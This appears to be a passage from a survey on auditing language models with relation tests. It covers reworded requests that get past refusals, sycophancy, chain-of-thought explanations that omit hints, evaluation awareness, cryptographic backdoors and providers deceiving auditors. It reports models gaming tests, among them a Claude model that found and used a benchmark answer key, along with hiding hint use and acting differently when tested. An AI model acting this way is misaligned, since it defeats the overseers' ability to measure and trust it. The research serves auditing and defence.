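At least 253 of the 312 apparent failures (81%) were therefore false alarms, and the researchers confirmed only 19 (6.1%). Counting each model separately, there were 3,417 reworded requests whose originals the models had refused. The violation rate for these was 9.1% based on the classifiers' judgements and 0.6% based on the people's.

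In Cho and colleagues' large trial of ordinary language tasks, people judged 62% of the violations to be real. One reason for the difference is that these models rarely fail. In a sample of 150 reworded requests, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but among the 312 apparent failures only 28% had. A model should answer a request that rewording has made harmless, but the test counts that answer as a failure. The better a model is at refusing harmful requests, the larger the share of apparent failures that come from these bad rewordings. Auditors therefore need to check the apparent failures separately, because even if a random sample of the follow-up inputs is sound, it reveals little about them.

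Moshood and colleagues checked the 19 confirmed failures against the nine claims from the system cards and found counterexamples to six. That count looks worse than it is, because four of the six claims were about how Claude handles mental health and self-harm. Claude had only one confirmed failure on that subject, so a single reply must have counted against all four. Claude's six confirmed failures on violent content, however, contradicted neither of the two claims that the requests covered.

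The counterexample to the claim about bias is open to dispute. Claude refused to list insults against one ethnic group but listed some when the request named another group, and did so again in all four reruns. However, the new wording also dropped the user's stated wish to use the insults, and Claude offered the list as possible material for education or content moderation. The claim came from a passage in the system card about a question-answering test for stereotypes, which stated that Claude's errors on that test did not lead to "unfair or stereotyped outputs". Anthropic could object that both the request and the subject had changed. Even the three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a refusal test could contradict, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

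A confirmed violation shows that a change of wording was enough to get help the model had refused to give. It contradicts a claim that the model always refuses, but testing a claim that it usually refuses requires measuring how often it does. Chance could also explain a violation. When the researchers sent the 312 reworded requests four more times, the classifiers labelled about 80% of the replies as compliant, so most of the behaviour was stable. But the researchers didn't resend the original requests, and the model might have answered some of those on a second try too.

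The absence of a violation is even weaker evidence, because people read only the cases that the classifiers had flagged and may have missed real failures. For the three claims without a confirmed failure, Moshood and colleagues write "no counterexample observed" rather than "verified", which is a good practice for any auditor.

### Answers that follow the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The matching metamorphic relation is that adding an opinion to a factual question should not change the answer. Adding the remark about a gut feeling, which shifted GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, was a test of this kind.

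Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from the MMLU benchmark and 198 on graduate-level science. It then answered each question again with a note saying that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed a particular wrong option was correct. The models switched to that option in 2,034 of 5,976 attempts, or 34%.

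Each model answered the original question only once, so some of these switches could be due to chance. But Young also moved the same wrong option to the top of the list, and the models switched to it only 186 times, or 3%. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced many more switches than that.

The 34% may not be flattery, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. A professor who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is right rises to 87%, so the model should switch from A to B. The professor in the test was always wrong, but the model had no information showing this.

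A tester can reduce this problem by using opinions that carry little information, such as a user's guess about a subject they admit to knowing nothing about. The tester can also attribute the same opinion to a stranger. A model that weighs evidence should treat the two guesses equally, while a model that flatters will follow the user's more often. The tester also has to leave out questions whose right answer depends on the user, such as which of two holidays they would enjoy more.

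The phrasing of an opinion also affects how sycophantic a model appears. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found a gap of 24 percentage points in its sycophancy scores between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. An auditor who tries only one phrasing could easily judge a model to be much more or much less sycophantic than it is.

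### Explanations that leave out the hint

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers and auditors would like to read it as an account of how the model reached the answer, and a relation can test whether that is safe. The tester adds a hint that points to one option. The answer may change, but if it does, the reasoning should mention the hint. Write a for the answer without the hint, a_h and r_h for the answer and reasoning with it, and t for the option the hint points to. The relation is

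a ≠ t and a_h = t ⇒ r_h mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They either gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers towards the suggested option, but the models' explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the cues.

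In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length did not indicate candour. The team also studied training in which a model learned to exploit hints for reward. The model began using hints more often, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

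Young gave 12 models the same six kinds of hint, worded more explicitly. The table leaves out the reordered options, which add no text for a model to mention in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each case. A second procedure also judged the cases, first by searching for keywords and then by passing the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Mentioned, according to Claude | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
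|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most for the professor hint because the keyword search accepted any reference to a professor or expert, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that notes the professor's view and then argues for the same option on its own grounds passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as judge, nearly twice what the Anthropic team had found for a model of that name. Young attributes the difference to the more explicit hints, the different standard for a mention, and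 possible updates to the model. Such a rate means little unless the auditor states in advance what counts as a mention.

Models also differed widely, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. The kind of hint can matter even more. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, a difference that a test using only harmful hints would have missed.

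In all these studies, the researchers could read the models' reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who saw only the answers would have counted violations in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone who also saw the reasoning. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", so a long chain of thought could match by accident, and the true gap may be smaller.

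GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. It may not have been concealing the hint, because the prompt asked the models only to select an option, and answering just "B" does that.

If auditors can see only a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary may leave out a hint that the reasoning mentioned. Auditors can instead ask the model to include an explanation in its answer and run the test on that, provided they report that they tested the explanation given to the user and not the reasoning behind it.

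Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a more basic objection. Any explanation in words leaves out much of what happens inside a model, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In tests on three small models, they took explanations that did not mention a hint and replaced them with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many set-ups, and in as many as 60% in one. In the cases where the answer changed, the explanation had contributed to it despite omitting the hint.

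They also drew 128 samples per question to estimate how often at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for 16 explanations approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was an answer key in metadata or a visual marker, drawing more samples hardly raised the figure.

One mention in 16 is a low standard. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 of them would include at least one mention 89% of the time, yet a user who reads a single explanation would usually not learn of the professor's influence. Given the objection, however, a violation shows only that the explanation left out something that affected the answer, not that the reasons given were invented or that the model was hiding anything. That is still enough to stop an auditor from relying on explanations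 to reveal such influences.

According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint might also act as a slight bias that builds up over many steps, without any single sentence mentioning it. Researchers can look for this by restarting the reasoning from different points and comparing the conclusions. They need access to the raw chain of thought and a way to resume it from the middle, which the leading developers' customers don't have.

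### Behaviour that depends on signs of a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during one evaluation that an out-of-place sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". By 2026, a model's recognition of a test could change the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues, citing Anthropic's incident report, describe how Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, were oddly specific. It guessed which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it.

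Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only this ability, not a model's propensity to wonder unprompted whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion. The model reads records of test and real conversations and judges which are which. The usual score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work, though even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

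Such scores don't show which features of a test let a model recognise it. The UK institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates signs in the task from signs in the surroundings by comparing tests with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Testers can remove a sign in the surroundings, such as a computer with no files except those needed for the task, but a task that offers an opportunity to sabotage a safety project looks suspicious anywhere. According to the case study, suspicion of the task itself may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that matter arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

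It also measures unprompted awareness by having a language model search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and people review what it finds. In one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9% of transcripts. A model that makes no such remarks may still recognise a test. By decoding internal activations into text, Anthropic found signs that a model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. It found such signs in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the analysis.

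Vishwarupe and colleagues collected these figures and conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they mention it. This is likely, but the 9% and the 26% come from different evaluations. The comparison with real conversations is also imperfect, because being tests is not the only way the programming problems differ from ordinary chats.

None of these numbers shows whether recognition changed what the model did. For that, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a relation between paired contexts. The tester presents the same task once with the usual signs of a test and once as it might appear in real use. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour in the test-like version and P_D the rate in the realistic one. The difference,

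P_T − P_D,

should be zero. They call it the evaluation differential. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 5% of test-like runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false, although the model passed the test comfortably. No single average over both kinds of context can reveal this. A model that misbehaves in every realistic run and no test-like run has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

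The best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Training against covert actions made them rarer in tests but also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less frequent when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models' awareness of being tested. The experiment doesn't show how the models act in real use, because they were still being tested when the researchers suppressed that reasoning.

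An auditor with only an API cannot intervene in the reasoning like this but can change what the model sees. They can remove a benchmark's typical formatting, rewrite the instructions in a customer's style, or fill an empty folder with plausible files. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest removing one sign at a time to find which ones matter, and asking people to tell the two versions apart without knowing their source. In a fairness test, the auditor can also vary the candidates' quality, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to make the test's purpose less obvious.

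The comparison requires many runs when the behaviour is rare. An auditor needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% in test-like runs to 2% in realistic ones.

If the auditor finds a difference in behaviour between the two versions, the cause may be something other than the model recognising a test. The realistic version may be harder, or the person or model scoring the replies may judge them differently in the new setting. The correct behaviour may also have changed. For example, an agent that deletes a database described as a disposable copy, but asks for confirmation when the description is missing, has responded to a fact about the database. The two versions must therefore differ only in signs that don't change what the model should do.

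A difference of zero is just as hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the signs, or it may have taken both versions for tests and behaved well in each. Asking it afterwards whether it was being tested doesn't settle the matter, because the question suggests a test, and a correct answer shows only that the model can guess correctly when asked. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is probably a collection of partly related phenomena, so a model might represent a context as a test internally without mentioning it or acting on it. Developers can look for that representation in the activations, but they would still have to show that it affects behaviour. An outside tester sees only the replies, and the provider may recognise the tester's queries even when the model does not.

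## 2020 to 2026: what queries through an API cannot reveal

An auditor who can only send queries may miss a fault because none of the queries triggers it, or because the provider gives auditors different answers than it gives customers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that more queries cannot make up for these problems and that auditors need more access.

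A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. According to Casper and colleagues, guessing works badly for failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger. Auditors also can't examine one part of a system, such as an input filter, separately. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. And when auditors do find a fault, they can learn little from the answers about what caused it or how to repair it.

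| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | A more efficient search for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, a study of what the model represents internally, and a search for abilities it normally hides |
| De facto white-box | The same analyses, run on the developer's servers | Nearly the same, but the auditor can't copy the weights |
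| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Better-aimed tests, and a way to trace a fault to a decision by the developer |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can show only whether it did so in the conversations the auditor tried. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues would count that as stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter either group. It would not be proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

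Some manipulation is hard to detect even with much more access than an API gives. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer who edits a model's parameters by hand, and another who trains many models and presents the one that looks best. An auditor who can only query the model would detect neither. An auditor with the code and training data would notice the edits but not the selection, because retraining with the same code and data would reproduce the selected model. To detect the selection, the auditor would also need the developer to register its selection method in advance.

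### The case for querying

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: queries are easy to repeat, the same test works whatever is inside the system, and the developer takes less risk than it would by sharing the model. An auditor with an ordinary paid account also doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Queries test the finished product, including its filters and system prompt, which an auditor with only the weights would not see.

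Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, so the disagreement is mostly about when they are enough. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests matching the access to the question. For example, having the weights helps an auditor find out whether further training would remove a model's safeguards. Companies have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 submission in which Google told the European Union that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as input-output auditing.

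Query results are faithful to the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor's queries resemble real use and the provider treats them like any other user's. The phrase "guaranteed to be faithful" in the defence of querying is therefore too strong.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs. If an auditor sends n random inputs, the probability that all of them miss the behaviour is

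(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million queries, an auditor who sends 100,000 queries has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The auditor would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. If the service answers 10 million similar requests a day, its users will encounter the behaviour about ten times a day.

After 100,000 queries without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, but only for the kind of input the auditor sampled.

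Testing pairs of inputs can also miss a hidden trigger. If neither input contains the trigger, the pair passes. If the trigger is a person's name that survives rewording, both inputs contain it, and the pair may pass because the model gives the same wrong answer twice. A relation test exposes the behaviour only if the change between inputs adds or removes the trigger. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger, such as a date or a company's name, can insert it into ordinary inputs and see whether the answers change. This works however rare the trigger is, but the auditor has to think of it first.

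A trigger may also be much more common in use than in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. If two models differ only in what they do when the trigger is present, and no test input contains it, the auditor sees identical answers from both and must give them the same risk estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them.

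Let ε be the trigger's share of test inputs, δ its share of inputs in use, and L the difference in average harm between inputs with and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that after m random test inputs, any method of estimating the risk has an average error, in the worst case, of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ε is one in a million, m is 100,000, δ is 20% and L is 1, the error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

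This bound assumes that the auditor keeps drawing inputs from the same unrepresentative source. The auditor could instead test the car in snow. For an auditor who can choose any input and use earlier answers to pick the next one, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is negligible with the same figures. According to Srivastava, a trigger that is common in use can stay hidden from such an auditor only if it depends on secret information.

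### A backdoor that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build such a trigger. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm hides a backdoor in the model that lets the firm change any decision by slightly altering the application.

The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The firm builds this check into the model, which treats one part of each application as the message and some insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever decision the firm wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.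 The firm could then sell applicants the digits that guarantee approval.

Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which this model and the original differ, so relation tests can't either. The backdoor violates the relation that changing a loan by one cent should not change the decision, but to see this, the auditor would have to hit on a valid signature by chance. If one string in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a trillion queries would have practically no chance of including it.

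The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. The proof applies to classifiers whose trainer sets out to deceive. It doesn't suggest that such backdoors are common, and an accidental fault has no digital signature to hide it from queries.

An auditor with white-box access might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't try to conceal it. But for two simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the full weights and training data. To plant one, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These results rest on stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are, and they don't cover large language models.

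The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could make several copies of each application, add small random changes to each copy, and average the model's results. The changes would spoil the signature. But they must be larger than those the backdoor relies on, and a firm that expects this defence can design the backdoor to survive it.

### Explanations made to order

An auditor might ask the provider to explain each decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to asking a nightclub bouncer why he turned someone away. A bouncer who rejects someone for their skin colour can blame their white shoes, and the explanation looks sound because the person did wear white shoes.

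A provider can automate this lie. It first makes a decision with a model that uses a factor such as age. It then builds a second model that doesn't use age but gives the same decision for this customer, and explains the second model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no one can detect the deception from a single explanation, because an honest provider could have given the same one.

A bouncer who turns someone away may falsely blame their white shoes. A second query can expose the lie if someone else gets in wearing white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan look for an "incoherent pair", two people who get different decisions although they differ only in attributes the provider denies using. Such a pair violates the invariance relation used in fairness tests.

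To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on a set of 1,000 German bank customers and swapped attributes between customers. Swapping the attribute that combined sex and marital status changed 0.27% of decisions. Swapping four sensitive attributes together changed 4.25%. By the formula for rare triggers, a 99% chance of finding a violation takes about 1,700 pairs in the first case and 107 in the second. (The paper gives 2,555 and 160, but those figures correspond to a 99.9% chance.)

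Le Merrer and Trédan consider this a serious obstacle. It is one for a single customer, but an auditor with API access can easily send a few thousand queries unless the provider limits requests or blocks the account, as they warn it might.

### Different answers for the auditor

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can change the answers it gives. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner library without Meta having to screen all its advertisements.

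A provider may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates for two groups and allows a gap of at most t. If the true gap in the sample is d and the smaller group has n people, the provider must change at least (d − t)n decisions. If 400 people are split equally between the groups and the gap is one percentage point over the limit, the provider needs to change only two decisions.

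The auditor can set a trap by including questions for which the provider's usual answer is already known, for example from its public API. Let k be the number of such questions. If the provider falsifies m of N answers and can't tell which questions are traps, it alters at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

With 2 false answers out of 400, 20 traps would catch the provider 9.5% of the time, and 100 traps would do so 39% of the time.

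Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the auditor's sample from the provider. The provider must answer a much larger set of questions and commit to those answers, and the auditor then retrieves some of them by a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which. A provider that knew the sample could change just enough answers to pass. Without that knowledge, it must falsify many more answers to allow for an unlucky sample, because the gap among 400 random people can easily be five percentage points larger than in the full set. The extra changes make it easier to catch. The protocol requires the provider's participation, so it suits a regulator who can impose it better than an outsider with an API key.

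### A new model after the audit

A provider can also answer every question honestly and replace the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the auditor may repeat its questions later, so the new model must give the same answers to those questions but can answer any others differently.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 of the 1,000 possible applicants in each of two groups and finds equal approval rates. The provider then switches to a model that makes the same decisions for those 200 people, but approves the other 900 in the first group and rejects the other 900 in the second. The gap in approval rates goes from zero to 90 percentage points, but repeating the original test would not detect the change.

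Godinot and colleagues prove that if the provider's models can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. The protection then depends only on the share of each group the auditor has tested, which is practically zero for a language model. In experiments on three datasets, flexible models such as boosted decision trees left far more room for this manipulation than simple linear models did, at least on the larger datasets.

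The theorem describes the worst case, and a provider would rarely want a model that treats people outside the sample the opposite way from those in it. Still, an audit result applies only to the model the auditor queried. The auditor has to ask new questions later to learn whether the result still holds.

### Another model under the same name

A company may also serve a different model from the one it advertises, usually to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the replies of 31 versions of Meta's Llama models, hosted by nine companies, with those of the original models. This was possible because anyone can download the originals.

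One test sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to a company's API and to a reference copy of the model, about ten times each, and measures how often two replies have the same character in the same position. If replies from the same source match each other more closely than replies from different sources do, the company is probably serving something other than the reference model. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a modified model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

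Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and one differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose versions all passed. A company whose version failed may have added a watermark, made a mistake in the settings, or quantised the model, which means storing the weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run, so a failure doesn't prove that the company swapped the model.

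Quantisation can be very hard to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, and the classifiers were right only 49% to 52% of the time. In earlier work, the same approach had distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model its name is no more reliable, because the provider can use the system prompt to make it give a different one. Token probabilities allow a stronger check where customers can still get them.

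The problem has already affected research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that had used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They tested eight models through each of three such services, using a method that identifies models by their replies to selected questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the method pointed to a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 replied more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

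All three services passed that check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. The cause is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also tried two detection methods on servers they controlled. The method that identifies models by their replies missed 5% of substitutions, and Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.7%.

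A company that substitutes another model for only some of its replies is harder to catch. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) considered a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several models, that secretly sent 30% of requests to a different model. Their method detected this 85% of the time on average when the two models were different enough. But 14 of 15 pairs of companies that claimed to serve the same model also differed measurably, because of quantisation and differences in low-level software. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these honest differences from partial substitution. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the replies a little, whereas partial substitution produces a few replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

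*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, since most models answer questions about common facts correctly. It caught all 155 model substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution. Because it needs the official API for comparison, it can expose a reseller that substitutes a model, but not a developer that changes the model behind its own API.

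Substitution also makes it harder to attribute a violation to a particular model. If a gateway sends 30% of requests to a second model at random, the two queries in a pair go to different models 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A violation of a valid relation would still count against the service, but each model might be consistent by itself. Auditors should therefore buy access directly from the developer where possible, and report where and when they sent each query.

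### Fresh questions and ordinary accounts

Cai and colleagues describe a provider that keeps a list of known benchmark questions and sends those to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Relation tests are a good defence against this. They need no answer key, so the auditor can write new questions for every audit and never publish them beforehand.

New questions don't hide an audit from a provider that recognises the account or the pattern of requests. Two nearly identical loan applications sent a few seconds apart look like a test, and a provider that spots them could pass any invariance test by repeating its first answer. The auditor can make the pair harder to spot by sending the two versions from different accounts, hours apart and among unrelated requests.

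An auditor can also send the same question from two accounts, one belonging to a declared auditor and the other to an ordinary customer. Both should get the same answer. The auditor first has to measure how often answers change within one account. If repeated questions get different verdicts 10% of the time within an account but 25% of the time between the two accounts, the provider is probably treating the accounts differently. Customers can also donate answers they have already received. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than data from simulated users, and a provider can't know in advance which customers will donate.

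None of this helps against a well-made backdoor, a model that recognises tests by itself, or an error that persists under every wording. It also can't prove which model produced an answer. Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify which model is running, but the provider has to install them.

Providers have a reason to hide violations but little reason to create them. A confirmed violation is therefore good evidence against the service, even if the auditor distrusts the provider. A low violation rate is much less convincing if the provider knew the auditor was sending the queries.

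## 2024 to 2026: relation tests in external audits

A relation test shows how a model answered particular inputs, and an audit has to judge whether those answers support a claim. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to find out what a robustness audit should cover. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. A robustness claim has to name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and an acceptance criterion (the result that counts as good enough). Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 44 requirements for such audits but have not yet tried them in a real one.

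### From a claim to a relation

The auditor starts from a claim the developer has made or a rule the developer must follow. For example, a developer might state that when its model refuses to help with stalking, rewording the request bypasses the refusal at most 1% of the time. An outsider with an API account can test this claim because it specifies the behaviour, the change and the limit. A claim such as "our model is robust" is too vague for any result to contradict.

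This claim implies the relation that if a model refuses a request, it should also refuse a reworded version. The developer can hardly dispute this, but it can dispute whether a particular reworded request is still for the same help. Two people should therefore compare the requests in each pair before they see any of the model's replies, and the auditor should drop the pairs on which they disagree.

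A relation based on a legal rule needs more justification. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring forbids rejecting people because of their race, but it may not settle whether a model's score can change by half a point when the applicant's name changes. The auditor has to explain in writing why the relation follows from the rule and where it has exceptions. If the developer already knows about the audit, the auditor can show it the relation, but not the inputs, and invite objections before the results are in, when they are more credible.

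### Limits to set before the first query

The auditor has to decide what counts as a violation in a single pair and how many violations would contradict the claim. In the stalking example, a reply might count as help if it contains at least one step that a stalker could use.

Suppose the auditor tests 300 random pairs in which the model refuses the original request. If the true violation rate is 0.99%, the formula for rare triggers gives a 5% chance of finding no violations, since (1 − 0.0099)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Finding none would therefore support the claim, because the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Finding seven or more would contradict the claim, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the rate were exactly 1%. One to six would leave it undecided. The auditor should write down all three outcomes in advance.

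The result holds only for the kind of input the auditor sampled. A test of 300 short requests in English doesn't measure how the model responds to requests in Polish, or to a user who keeps pressing it over a long conversation. The result also depends on how accurately the replies are judged. If a classifier misses half of the violations, finding none in 300 pairs limits the true rate to about 2%.

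The pairs also have to be independent. Thirty requests reworded ten ways each also make 300 pairs, but if the model treats every rewording of a request alike, they count as only 30 independent pairs. Finding no violations in 30 would put the upper bound on the violation rate at about 9.5%. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns against the similar mistake of treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent observations.

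The auditor can draw the inputs from any large collection that resembles real use. The LLMORPH tool from Cho and colleagues can send these inputs to a model through OpenAI's API. An auditor who wants to find failures may prefer inputs that look likely to cause them, but should report those results separately. Such targeting may not help, since *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used automatic signals to choose prompts and could not show that this found more errors than random choice with the same number of queries.

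### Telling a real change from chance

To tell whether the rewording caused a violation, the auditor has to send both versions of the request many times. Suppose the model refuses the original in all 20 runs but complies with a rewording in 6 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the wording made no difference. There are 40 replies, of which 6 are compliant, and the chance that all 6 fall among the 20 replies to the rewording is

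(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) × (15/35) ≈ 0.01.

A split just as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.02.

The result of 6 in 20 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if this were the only comparison. But if the auditor tests 50 pairs and no rewording has any effect, a 5% chance of error in each test gives a 92% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that lowers the threshold to 0.001, which the result does not meet.

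The stricter threshold makes real effects easy to miss. To meet it with 20 runs of each version and no compliance with the original, the model would have to comply with the rewording at least 10 times. If the rewording works 30% of the time, that will happen in fewer than 5% of audits. Fifty runs of each version would raise the chance of detection to about 92%, but testing 50 pairs would then take 5,000 queries. An alternative that uses fewer queries is to run each version 20 times and retest only the suspicious pairs. The auditor then corrects for the number of pairs retested and ignores the first set of replies, because they were used to choose those pairs.

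Six harmful replies contradict a claim that the model never helps with stalking, whatever the p-value. The auditor needs the significance test only to show that the change of wording affected the replies.

### Comparing open-ended replies

Fisher's test works when each reply is classified as a refusal or a non-refusal. For free text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that compares whole sets of replies and needs neither labels nor weights.

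The auditor collects k replies to the original prompt and k to the changed one. As Cho and colleagues did, the auditor uses an embedding model to measure how similar any two replies are in meaning. The auditor compares the original replies with each other, which shows how much they vary by chance, and then with the replies to the changed prompt. The effect size measures how far apart these two sets of similarity scores are.

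To find out whether chance could explain the effect, the auditor mixes all 2k replies, splits them at random into two groups of k, and calculates the effect size again. After B such shuffles, of which c gave an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

(1 + c)/(1 + B).

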